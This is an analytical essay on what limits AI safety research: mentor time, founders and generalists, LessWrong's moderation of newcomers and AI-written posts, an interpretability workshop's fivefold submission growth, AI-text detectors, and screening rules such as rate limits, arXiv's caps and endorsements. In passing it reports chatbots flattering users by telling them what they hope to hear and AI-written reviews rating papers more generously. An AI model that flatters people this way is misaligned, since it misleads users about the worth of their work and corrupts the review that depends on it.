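| AI Safety Camp, plan for 40 projects | Over 150 | 40 projects | At least 10 hours per lead | About 2.7 hours, including the lead's own research |

MATS fellows get more help than the table suggests. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, they often get two or three hours a week with their mentor and typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week and help them when they get stuck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so managers can take over some of the mentors' work.

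If each of SPAR's 80 projects took 2 hours of its mentor's time a week for 13 weeks, mentors spent about 2,100 hours on the round. That is enough time for about 1,000 two-hour reviews, although not all SPAR mentors are experienced enough to give a senior review.

Mentors might not agree to review volunteers' work instead of mentoring. SPAR tells them that they will get help with their own research and meet people they may later want to hire. Reviewing a stranger's forum post offers neither. Anthropic has found mentors for more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but those fellows investigate questions that the company considers a priority. Experienced researchers evidently can find hours for newcomers who work on the researchers' problems, but most volunteers with a finished project of their own have nothing comparable to offer.

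AI could make this bargain less attractive to mentors. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers get far more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because juniors often accept bad code. The employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. These interviews are a year old, and the change may have gone further. If an agent can run a mentor's experiments with less supervision than a student needs, mentors will have less reason to take students, and programmes may have to pay them or appeal to their sense of duty. SPAR's growth up to spring 2026 showed no sign of this.

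### Founders, generalists, grantmakers and jobs

People who run mentorship programmes disagree about what the field lacks, and each tends to name something their own organisation provides or needs. Their claims therefore call for some caution, but they also see shortages that outsiders would miss.

Kidd thinks the main constraints are training programmes and founders. Kidd argues that the field can't grow ten- or a hundredfold in eight years by adding staff to existing organisations, and that the field discourages founders by giving researchers more status. Kidd also thinks there is enough good work to go round, and lists research agendas that could absorb many more people, from interpretability to AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Kidd is a founder, acknowledges the conflict of interest, and describes the post as hot takes with less support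 than they should have.

Critics replied that large organisations such as Google DeepMind could already take on plenty of people. Nanda struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. If that is right, founders and mentors come from the same pool, and a senior researcher who leaves to start an organisation may have less time to mentor until the new organisation has trained its own people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that founders were scarce.

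There is a little more support for a shortage of new agendas. Employers told MATS Research that they now mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on existing agendas. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work. Such people need research taste, which employers considered the hardest skill to teach.

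Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety groups, argue that the binding constraint is a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and recruiters. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research one may attract hundreds, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They count more than 20 research fellowships, which will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programmes for non-researchers, which will train around 300. They base their argument on two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and the post in which they make it also announced a residency for generalists.

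Their figures suggest that generalists are harder to hire than researchers, but that doesn't make generalists the binding constraint in the sense used here. An organisation may search for months for a chief of staff and still produce more research by adding a supervisor. Kairos and Constellation decline to say which kind of person has more impact. SPAR's growth partly supports their argument, because it depended on people who recruited mentors, advertised projects and handled the administration. A good organiser may bring in far more mentoring than one extra mentor could.

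The evidence on grantmakers is similar. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Julian Hazell, formerly of the large funder Coefficient Giving, who said that overstretched grantmaking teams often leave promising opportunities unfunded. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team. But one grantmaker warned that when a senior person moves into grantmaking, the loss to their previous work may outweigh the gain. Founding, grantmaking and mentoring all draw on much the same people, so several of these shortages may be a single shortage of experienced people.

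A lack of jobs is different, because more mentors could make it worse. Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers in the field at a few thousand. If 2,000 or more people finish research fellowships in a year and most of them want to stay, employers would have to expand enormously to hire them. This exaggerates the problem, since some fellows are students and the same person may go through SPAR and then MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that 80 percent of people who completed MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. But MATS is among the most prestigious programmes, and shorter or remote ones may well do worse. By their 2025 fundraiser, the organisers of AI Safety Camp had concluded that the field's bottlenecks had shifted from training to money for salaries and the management of organisations.

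People who can't find a job may apply for another fellowship, which lowers acceptance rates further and makes mentors look scarcer. Others will keep doing research in the evenings without a mentor and post what they find on a forum.

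## How much unsolicited work reaches forums and workshops, and who reads it?

On LessWrong, a moderator has to approve a newcomer's first post before it appears. The first person to read a volunteer's research is therefore often a moderator, who may not be an alignment researcher.

Raemon, one of the moderators, wrote in July 2025 that about 30 new users were waiting on a typical morning, and that 60 was fairly common. Raemon guessed that the team rejected more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, for posting text written by a language model. A colleague's table gave a lower figure of about eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one at first, but it left out another 80 comments that month. Raemon thought the queue might look longer than it was because moderators disliked the task and put it off, so several days' posts bunched together.

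Both figures greatly overstate how much alignment research arrives. LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, a public list of what moderators reject, showed ten rejected posts at one point in mid-2025. They included a three-dimensional model of time, a plan for an economy based on responsibility, and an argument that consciousness resolves the paradoxes of quantum physics. Only one of the ten mentioned AI alignment in its opening. Ten posts are a tiny sample, but clearly 30 new users in a morning don't necessarily bring 30 pieces of alignment research.

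### From awakened chatbots to plausible experiments

Raemon described the queue twice, about eight months apart. In the July 2025 account, 10 to 20 people a day were announcing that they had discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the model to play an AI that was becoming aware. Raemon wished someone would write a standard reply, and another user wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025). It explains that chatbots are very good at inferring what a user hopes to hear, so their enthusiasm for an idea is almost no evidence of its quality.

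Chatbots were probably sending these people to LessWrong as well. One user spent 20 minutes asking various models where to post this kind of work, and all of them recommended the site. The length of the queue could change whenever the chatbots' recommendations do, so it is a poor measure of how many people want to do alignment research.

By the time of the second account, around March 2026, Raemon was seeing far fewer awakenings. Newcomers now tended to say they and ChatGPT had spent months on machine-learning experiments, such as disabling part of a model or altering its activations. Many said they had a degree in another subject and had made a good-faith effort to check their work. The posts sounded plausible but usually didn't explain why the experiment should interest anyone. Moderators disagreed about whether a couple of the posts were legitimate.

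When a commenter asked whether the technical work was real, Raemon guessed that many authors had built and run the code they described, then tested the altered model by asking it simple questions whose answers didn't mean much. The invented honesty experiment had the same flaw. A moderator can reject a post about an awakened chatbot after one paragraph, but has to read one of these experiments as far as the test to find out what is wrong with it.

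Fluent prose makes such flaws easier to miss. In the comments on Raemon's second account, one user, who thought AI-written posts could be useful, pasted a chatbot's version of their own comment and called it an improvement. Raemon replied that the original had raised a real difficulty, while the chatbot's version mostly restated the problem as if that solved it. The user reread the AI version, agreed, and admitted that because it had looked good enough at first glance, they hadn't scrutinized it as they would have their own writing.

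### Minutes to reject, hours to answer

Posts plainly written by an AI take little time to reject. Another moderator said the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting about a dozen of them, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. That is roughly a minute per post and 30 to 90 hours a year. A full two-hour review of each of the 12 would take 24 hours of reviewer time a day.

LessWrong's moderators estimate that clear cases take little human time, and one critic of the site's policy suspected that even this overstated the work. The critic searched the moderation log and found about 12 posts in six months that moderators had rejected by hand under the AI-writing rule, while software handled the great majority. By comparison, LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone. The search covered only one of the log's labels, so it probably missed some rejections, but the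 result is consistent with the moderators' estimate. Clear cases take even less of senior reviewers' time, since most senior reviewers never see them.

Borderline work takes longer to review. Moderators rejected two of the ten posts in the mid-2025 log as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". The label suggests that they rejected these posts without deciding whether they were any good. This is a sensible way to save time if few difficult posts are good, but nobody finds out how many are.

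A useful reply takes even longer. In 2023, the moderators drafted answers for rejected authors, warning that they might not respond to messages and could not manage a long exchange. In 2026, Raemon thought the team should probably do more for the new experimenters, beginning by telling them that their first round of work was "basically fake" and how to start over. But Raemon doubted that many would want to scrap the project and spend weeks on background reading.

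Newcomers also differ in the advice they need. A commenter compared two imaginary newcomers. One writes code that correctly finds simple concepts in a model's activations, unaware that academics did the same three years ago. This person needs a summary of the literature and could then do something new. The other copies numbers from one model into ChatGPT and asks how it feels about them. This person should take a few computer science courses first. An expert can tell the two apart in minutes, but a moderator without that expertise may send both the same form rejection.

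Some replies to unsolicited work will be wasted. One commenter argued that LessWrong had always tolerated weak posts from students because feedback motivated and taught them, whereas a person passing on a chatbot's output may learn nothing from feedback. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum took the opposite view, that people stay stuck on a bad idea until somebody explains what is wrong with it. Whether a reply is worthwhile depends largely on whether the author would act on it, which is hard to tell from a first post.

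The Effective Altruism Forum has been more lenient than LessWrong. It labels posts that a detector identifies as AI-written but leaves many of them up. One daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly long ones by new users, and found even the titles exhausting. Another user replied that such posts do little harm because they get few votes, so few people see them. That is true for most readers, but the one who complained had been looking through unpopular posts on purpose, to give newcomers a chance. If moderators don't filter posts, the work falls on the people most willing to read a stranger's research, and they may give up.

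### A workshop that grew more than fivefold

Workshops keep better records than forums because they have deadlines and make a decision on every paper. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times alongside large machine-learning conferences. After the 2026 meeting, the workshop's three programme chairs went back over the submissions and reviews from all three meetings.

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the rise from 320 to 801 took only seven months. From 2024 to 2026, single-author papers rose from 9 to 24 percent of submissions, or from about 13 to about 190, which accounts for more than a quarter of the growth. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from 6 to 19 percent, and one person was first author on six.

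Those figures cannot show how many authors were volunteers, because a lone author may be an outsider working in the evenings or a doctoral student. The chairs also did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the natural growth of a young field. The workshop was also easy to enter, because the organisers welcomed work at any stage (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

The chairs had allowed five weeks between the deadline and the decisions. They read hundreds of abstracts and, although they are specialists in the subject, often read one three times without understanding its claims. They then used two automated screens. One flagged abstracts that a detector rated as heavily AI-written, and the other checked every bibliography for references that didn't exist. A chair looked at each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references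 were egregious. The chairs desk-rejected 59 papers this way, meaning they declined them before any reviewer saw them.

The other 742 papers went to reviewers, who frequently complained about low-effort AI-generated work. If each paper had two one-hour reviews, the reviewers needed almost 1,500 hours, and the desk rejections saved them another 118. The chairs could have saved more time by rejecting every paper with a high detector score, but they would have been rejecting papers whose content nobody had judged.

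Many of the submissions were also good enough to accept. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, and the chairs added a virtual tier to avoid rejecting good papers for lack of space. So more than 200 papers presumably met the workshop's standard in 2026, more than it received in total in 2024. Accepted work rose along with submissions, perhaps because review wasn't the binding constraint there, but the workshop must also have recruited many more reviewers over the same period, and its standard may have slipped. To tell whether submissions or reviewers limited accepted work, someone would have to know how many good papers the 2024 reviewers could have found among the 2026 submissions.

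### What an AI-text detector measures

The chairs used Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote from patterns in the wording. They split each paper into chunks, flagged every chunk that scored above 0.75, and recorded the share flagged. They took the method from a NeurIPS (2026) analysis, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, in which 273 of 969 submissions scored 100 percent.

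Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI text. According to NeurIPS, internal and external audits found that it wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of human writing. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) reports that University of Chicago economists put the rate at 0.5 percent or lower, and that Pangram is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text. At 0.5 percent, it would wrongly flag about four of the 801 papers if people had written them all. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote or heavily reworded the text.

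A score from an AI-text detector is no evidence of who had the idea, whether the experiment took place, or whether the result matters. In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that software would reject posts that scored too high, even from established users. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, replied that AI had helped him substantially with several of his popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. The moderators ran the four posts he listed through their detector, and all four scored zero.

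The write-up of a careful experiment may score close to 100 percent on an AI-text detector if a chatbot translated it into English. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises people who need a translation to post in broken English instead, because experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless papers in the chatbots' style and now stop reading when they recognise it. This habit is reasonable, but they will also miss any good paper written that way.

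At the workshop, papers that read as AI-written did worse. More than 90 percent of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text, and the other accepted tiers fell in between. The screening rules explain part of this pattern, since a high AI-writing score on the abstract was one of the two ways a paper could become a candidate for desk rejection. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot. But the pattern holds across all the tiers, so heavy AI writing probably goes with weaker research on average.

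Reviewers also used AI. In 2024 people had apparently written nearly all the reviews. By 2026 half the reviews contained at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17 percent were flagged in full. A count of completed reviews therefore overstates how much careful reading people did. Some reviewers may have read the paper and had a chatbot write up their notes, but the detector can't distinguish them from reviewers who only uploaded the file.

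Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human ones. That gap could have come from differences between the papers each group reviewed, so the chairs also looked at 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average and were also higher on all four component ratings.

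Comparing scores for the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who hand their reviews to a chatbot may be busier, less expert or kinder. Nor did anyone establish which scores were right, and human reviewers may have been too hard on papers whose style annoyed them. More likely, the AI-written reviews were too generous, since chatbots tend to praise whatever people show them, but 24 papers are too few to settle it. If the AI-written reviews were too generous, the papers that most need sceptical reviewers are getting more lenient ones.

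### Good work that nobody counts

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much good work moderators and reviewers reject, or how many accepted posts never get a reply from an expert, though both would be very useful. There are stories, such as *Issue with AI alignment*, in which a newcomer to LessWrong who had wanted feedback but got a rejection wonders how many other users had the same experience. We can't tell from one such story whether the moderators missed anything of value.

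The missing numbers matter because even a tiny error rate could add up. If moderators turn away eight newcomers a day, the lower of the two estimates, they turn away about 2,900 a year. If one in a hundred of those newcomers could contribute something worthwhile, LessWrong loses 29 useful contributors a year, which would be serious for a field with a few thousand researchers. If it is one in a thousand, LessWrong loses three, and the moderators are doing about as well as anyone could.

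LessWrong publishes its rejected posts, so an outsider could check how often moderators reject good work. A few experienced researchers could read 300 randomly chosen rejected posts between them in 25 hours, at five minutes per post. If one in a hundred were good and the researchers could recognise it, they would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding none, so finding none would suggest that moderators rarely reject good work. The researchers would first have to exclude posts on topics like quantum consciousness, because otherwise the result would mostly reflect how few rejected posts are about alignment.

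Expert replies are harder to count. Someone could check every alignment post by a newcomer over three months for comments from people with published alignment research, but this would miss experts who read a post and had nothing to add. Votes are no substitute, since Raemon had already seen posts that were clearly chatbot output reach a score of about 20.

### Do forums reward what is already familiar?

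Some users think good work goes unnoticed because of groupthink, which more reviewers wouldn't fix. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a thread for feedback on the site, the alignment researcher TurnTrout complained of groupthink, saying that people often accepted each step of an argument but still rejected its conclusion, which was usually unpopular. TurnTrout also thought that much alignment theory couldn't be proved wrong because it made no testable predictions.

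Another user defended having a status hierarchy around good alignment research, saying that it almost certainly fails to match real progress to some degree, but that prestige is what gets useful work done. A third user replied that such a mismatch could sustain itself. If nobody can measure good alignment research directly, research counts as good when high-status researchers say it is. Newcomers then gain status by doing the kind of research those researchers already approve of, and later help judge the next generation by the same standard.

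The Alignment Forum admits members by reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers can join only after gaining "significant trust" from existing members, and that a professional job in alignment isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was far easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Altair was not judging finished work, but a busy reader choosing between two posts faces much the same temptation to favor the author they know.

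LessWrong's moderators have answered versions of this complaint for years. In 2023 a critic pointed out that people on the site resented academics for ignoring them because they lacked credentials, yet wanted to ignore newcomers who hadn't read LessWrong's favourite texts. A moderator replied that established members can explain the basics to a few newcomers, but that discussions that depend on shared knowledge become impossible if newcomers threaten to outnumber them. The moderators also said that they tried not to reject posts merely because they disagreed with them, and that a newcomer could do well by arguing against the reasons behind a popular view.

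That explains why moderators look for signs that an author knows the standard arguments, but such a filter will favour people who share the site's assumptions even if moderators apply it fairly. They haven't always done so, and admitted in the March 2026 announcement that they had enforced their old rule on AI writing mostly consistently against new users but "very inconsistently" against existing ones. When Nanda offered to vouch for his AI-assisted posts as if he had written every word, a moderator answered that many new users said the same thing while posting slop. Nanda's record is a good reason to believe him, but a newcomer with an equally good post has no record and needs somebody to read it.

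Hiding authors' names would remove some of this advantage. The user who described the self-sustaining standard wanted contests in which judges compare two anonymous proposals point by point, and the interpretability workshop already hides names from its reviewers. But anonymity doesn't help research that seems unimportant to its judges.

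## Can quick triage protect reviewers without losing good work?

Triage means deciding quickly, when a submission arrives, whether it gets attention and in what order. A LessWrong moderator who skims a post for a minute and rejects it is doing triage. Nobody can judge an experiment properly in a minute, but triage can still save a lot of senior time if the submissions that pass contain a higher share of good work than the full set. Large venues have little choice about using it. ICLR explained in its submission policies for 2027 that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified people to look at everything, and that beginners can miss common mistakes in experimental design.

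### How much a rough screen can gain

In the invented example, 20 of 400 submissions are good. Senior reviewers have 200 hours, in which they read 100 submissions at random and find five good ones. Suppose someone first skims all 400 and passes 90 percent of the good pieces and 20 percent of the rest. The reviewers then receive 18 good pieces and 76 poor ones. Reading all 94 takes 188 hours, so they find all 18. Finding that many by reading at random would take 720 hours.

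Even a much worse screen helps. If it passes only half the good work and the same 20 percent of the rest, reviewers find ten good pieces. If they read at random, they would find only five and never reach the other three quarters of the good work.

| Good work passed | Other work passed | Pieces sent on | Hours to read them all | Good ones found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | No screen | 400 | 800 | 5 |
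| 90% | 20% | 94 | 188 | 18 |
| 50% | 20% | 86 | 172 | 10 |
| 90% | 60% | 246 | 492 | about 7 |
| 20% | 5% | 23 | 46 | 4 |

The screen in the last row does worse than no screen, but only because the reviewers stop after 46 hours. If they spent the other 154 hours on randomly chosen rejects, they would find about three more good pieces and do better than with no screen. Any screen that passes a larger share of the good work than of the bad will beat random reading, as long as reviewers spend their spare hours on the rejects.

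Screening 400 submissions at five minutes each takes 33 hours. If senior reviewers do this themselves, they have time to read only 83 of the 94 pieces that pass, and they find about 16 good ones instead of 18. That is still three times as many as they would find without screening.

The table doesn't show whose work gets lost. Random reading finds less good work, but it gives every author the same one-in-four chance of being read. A screen that loses half the good work might lose it evenly across authors, or it might lose nearly everything by newcomers, people who write poor English, or people with unusual ideas. If the losses are uneven, the same authors will be missed every time, and the ten good pieces that pass may be the ones the field would most easily have found without the screen.

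### Limiting how often people submit

The entry rules that take the least reviewer time limit how often an author can submit, without assessing the new piece of work. LessWrong does this with karma, a user's running total of votes for and against. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the thresholds as of January 2025. A user with less than 5 karma can publish two posts a week and three comments a day. At −1 or below, the limits drop to one post every two weeks and one comment a day. Harsher limits, down to one post every four weeks, depend on the votes on a user's last 20 contributions and on how many different people voted against them.

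The moderator who designed the limits compared them to a spam filter. The moderator apologized that they would occasionally be unfair to newcomers who posted in good faith, but said those people could try again the next day. That is true of comments, but the wait for another post is two weeks. A volunteer who finishes an experiment every few months wouldn't notice the post limit. The comment limit could hurt more, because for new users it also covers replies under their own posts. If a newcomer's experiment attracts ten questions from researchers, answering them all takes four days, or ten if the newcomer's karma is negative.

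Rate limits rely on ordinary readers' votes, so they take no senior time, but ordinary readers may misjudge technical work. One commenter complained of a rate limit that followed downvotes on a comment the commenter considered plainly correct. The moderator agreed that this user probably shouldn't have been limited, and called comments that need a lot of background knowledge "a legitimately tricky problem". Cranks also make technical-looking points, and too many of them drive away people doing real work. The moderator knew of no simple fix. (The commenter later reported that complaining had ended the limit.)

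The safeguard against grudges was also weak. Harsher limits require several downvoters, but anyone who comments a lot collects a few, even if most readers like their comments. One angry person with a strong vote can then trigger the limit. LessWrong has since applied the escalating limits only to users whose total karma is negative, because its measure of downvotes produced too many false alarms.

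Some users suspect that the votes punish disagreement. The moderator replied that good dissent does well on LessWrong, where the most upvoted post was for a long time a critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk organisation close to the site. The moderator thought most of the people who complained had argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies. But the moderator also thought that weak posts usually gain a few votes if they agree with the site's consensus and lose some if they disagree. A beginner's mediocre first attempt is therefore more likely to trigger a limit if it challenges a popular view.

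### Caps on papers

arXiv, the free archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, introduced a limit that doesn't depend on votes. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from October 1 each person could submit two papers a month. arXiv had received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

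Rejected papers count towards the cap, according to The Insider (2026), because moderators spend time on them too. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, the cap is well targeted, since most researchers will never reach it. It also doesn't require anyone to judge quality, and it leaves the choice of papers to the author, who usually has some idea which are best.

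Groups can get around it, because a paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers.

Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The number of support tickets would be a better guide than total submissions, because moderators could be better off with more submissions if the most prolific authors sent fewer weak papers while thousands of others sent one more each.

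Limiting each first author to one submission would probably do little for volunteer alignment research. At the interpretability workshop in 2026, 19 percent of the 801 submissions came from people who were first author on more than one. The limit would have removed at least 76 papers, or about a tenth. That reduction is worth having, but the limit wouldn't help when several hundred people send one paper each.

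How a venue enforces its cap also matters. Several large AI conferences in 2025 limited papers per author and rejected the excess in order of submission number, regardless of quality. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) treats choosing which papers to reject as an optimisation problem. If two authors are each one paper over the limit and have written one paper together, rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, while rejecting by submission number might remove two separate papers. On 11 years of ICLR data, the method preserved up to 19 percent more papers. Conferences could also ask authors which paper to withdraw.

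SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, used a blunter method. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models and theories about AI's future, and considered some empirical research on AI in society case by case. The pause was meant to relieve moderators, push authors towards other outlets and give SocArXiv time to write a policy. This kind of triage loses almost all the good work on the excluded topics, but authors learn immediately that they should go elsewhere. An alignment forum can't close to papers about AI, but it could pause a category that produces very little of value, such as conversations with supposedly awakened chatbots.

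Venues can also limit each reviewer's workload directly. TMLR, a machine-learning journal that assigns papers throughout the year, gives each reviewer no more than six a year by default. At two hours per paper, that is 12 hours per reviewer, so supplying the 200 hours in the invented example would take 17 reviewers. The limit protects reviewers, but by itself it only shifts the burden to authors, who wait longer. A venue could let people who review submit more papers, but this would favour experienced authors, because newcomers may not yet be able to review.

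### Asking someone to vouch, or to pay

Since January 21, 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Before that, an email address from a reputable academic or research institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was a response to fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the same section don't need an endorsement.

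Submissions nevertheless reached their September record eight months later. Vouching may still have stopped some fraud, but much of arXiv's problem lay elsewhere. Boboris described a sharp rise in submissions per author, and an endorsement rule for first-time submitters does nothing about people who are already in. CERN Courier reports that arXiv's rejection rate has climbed and that the number of submissions held for a closer look has climbed faster. Many of those are rejected anyway after staff and volunteers have spent time on them, so a screen that flags papers for a second look saves less time than one that accepts or rejects them outright.

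Vouching is especially hard on volunteers. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but someone who studies alignment in the evenings may know no established author. The old rule was little help to volunteers either if they had no institutional address. They now have to ask strangers for endorsements, which mean very little if the stranger signs without reading the paper. A conscientious stranger will want to read it first, so the work returns to the same senior people the vouching rule was supposed to protect.

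Requiring an endorsement also screens people rather than work, so it can let through a weak paper by somebody with good contacts. This is less of a problem if an endorsement only gets a newcomer a first reading. Mentors on part-time programmes could provide endorsements with little extra work, since they have already spent months with their participants. People who never got into a programme would still need another route, such as a lottery that selects a few unendorsed submissions for review.

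A refundable deposit could screen submissions without relying on an author's contacts. Suppose a workshop charges $50 per submission and refunds it if a reviewer judges the work serious, whether or not the paper is accepted. An author with a 95 percent chance of a refund loses $2.50 on average, while one with a 20 percent chance loses $40. In Bergstrom and Gross's terms, the deposit raises the cost of submitting mostly for people who haven't put in much work. Making the refund depend on acceptance would be worse, because it would also deter careful authors with risky ideas.

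The deposit only deters authors who know their work is weak. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a breakthrough will expect the refund and pay. The $50 is also much harder for a student in a poor country to afford than for a software engineer. The workshop could waive it for people who can't afford it, but then somebody has to handle the waivers, along with complaints from authors who didn't get their money back. Deposits therefore look more useful against people who send ten careless papers than against sincere beginners.

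### Rejecting AI-written text

A commenter under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that language models have greatly weakened. Some venues now try to restore this evidence of effort by refusing AI-written text.

In 2026 NeurIPS did so in its track for position papers, which argue for a view about machine learning. The rules allowed authors to use AI in their research but required them to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing. Authors also had to state how they had used it. The organisers then ran Pangram, which flagged every chunk of text in 273 of the 969 submissions, or 28 percent. The figure was 8 percent a year earlier and zero among 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

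The organisers didn't reject all 273. Each chunk was 250 to 350 words long, and they worried that Pangram might flag a whole chunk when AI had written only a small part of it, so they repeated the check with chunks of about 100 words. Only 2 percent of papers then scored 100 percent, and the share scoring at least 90 percent fell from 43 percent to 13 percent. Part of this drop came from weaker detection. Ten ChatGPT-generated test papers all scored 100 percent with the longer chunks, but none did with the shorter ones, although seven still scored at least 90 percent.

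They also took 100-word passages from ten papers published in 2022 and had a language model alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged the clear violations, such as a passage written from a one-sentence plan, but none of the passages in which the model had done only what the rules allowed, such as proofreading. It never flagged a passage when the model had written a fifth or less of it. Ten passages is a small sample, but running the test before rejecting anyone was much better than simply trusting the first result.

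The organisers desk-rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal. For 77 of them, a score of at least 90 percent was enough. Another 79 scored at least 80 percent and had some further mark against them, such as an author with several solo papers or another desk rejection. The remaining 22 scored at least 50 percent, and their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. A further 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 percent, and the organisers gave their authors until June 15 to prove that they had followed the rules.

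Those authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The organisers argued that authors who use AI heavily should keep such records, because the research community shouldn't have to do the work of sorting careful users from careless ones. The rule is fair to professionals who know about it in advance. An author who drafts in Portuguese and has a model translate could provide the original as evidence, if they kept it. But the organisers classed translation as a borderline use, and a non-native writer whose paper scored above 90 percent had no ordinary way to explain the score.

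At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, the position track's 178 desk rejections saved reviewers nearly 1,100 hours. Nobody knows how many of those papers were good, because the organisers were enforcing a rule about writing and didn't judge the arguments. At the interpretability workshop, a chair looked at each flagged paper before making any of the 59 desk rejections. The position track's organisers had a reason to be stricter, because they thought AI writing offers little benefit in a paper made up of argument. That reason is weaker for an experimental paper, where the evidence is in the code and data.

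Labelling AI text is a milder option. LessWrong has authors put it in marked blocks, which its detector ignores, though lightly edited text needs no label. The moderators mainly worry that readers take a post as testimony of its author's beliefs, when a model may have inserted claims the author wouldn't defend. Neel Nanda objected that he would read such a label as a sign of probable slop and skip the block. If most readers do the same, labelling is close to rejection, though curious readers can still look. The Effective Altruism Forum's labels presumably have a similar effect.

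LessWrong holds newcomers to a higher standard, and told them that a first post made up mostly of labelled blocks would probably not be approved. When a commenter asked whether skilled users could be trusted to judge their own AI-assisted writing, a moderator said that many users with high karma misjudged it too, though less often than new ones. The moderators offered to check heavily edited posts before publication if the author asked. This exception is sensible, but it would become impractical if hundreds of people used it.

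### Finding the good work that a screen rejected

Reviewers see only what a screen passes, so they can't easily tell how much good work it rejects. In the invented example, 19 percent of what reviewers read is good if the screen passes 90 percent of the good work, and 12 percent is good if it passes half. Either is a big improvement on the original 5 percent, so reviewers would probably be pleased. If the screen passes half, nobody notices that ten good pieces are missing because nobody knows that 20 arrived.

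LessWrong's public list of rejected posts gives outsiders a chance to notice good work that was turned away. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators previously had to either approve weak first posts and let readers vote them down, or reject them out of public view. Now they show rejected posts on a separate page, usually with a reason. Standard reasons include beginner-level writing about AI, failure to address earlier discussion, and an introduction that doesn't make the point clear. Anyone who disagrees with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about it.

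One user who looked through the list of rejected submissions reported sore eyes and greater respect for the moderators. People who browse this way stop early and open whatever catches their attention, and complaints come from confident authors, whose work isn't necessarily better. Auditing a random sample of the rejected submissions avoids both problems.

In the invented example, the better screen rejects 306 pieces, two of them good, while the worse one rejects 314, ten of them good. If reviewers read 50 random rejects in full, they have a 70 percent chance of finding no good work with the better screen and a 17 percent chance with the worse one. Finding none is therefore about four times as likely with the better screen, which makes it useful but far from conclusive evidence. Reading those 50 pieces would take 100 hours, half of all the senior time available.

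Spreading the audit over five rounds makes it manageable. If the screen stays the same, reviewers could read ten rejects per round, which would take 20 hours. The better screen already leaves them 12 hours to spare, so they would leave only four of the passed pieces unread and lose less than one good piece per round. They might also find good work among the rejects.

Another check, which uses no senior time, is to mix known good work into the pile. The organisers could take 50 pieces that experts already value, remove the authors' names, and count how many the screeners pass. If 45 get through, the pass rate for good work of that kind is around 90 percent. The screeners would have to be people who don't recognise the pieces. The test will also overstate the pass rate for unusual ideas, because work that experts already value tends to look like what they expect.

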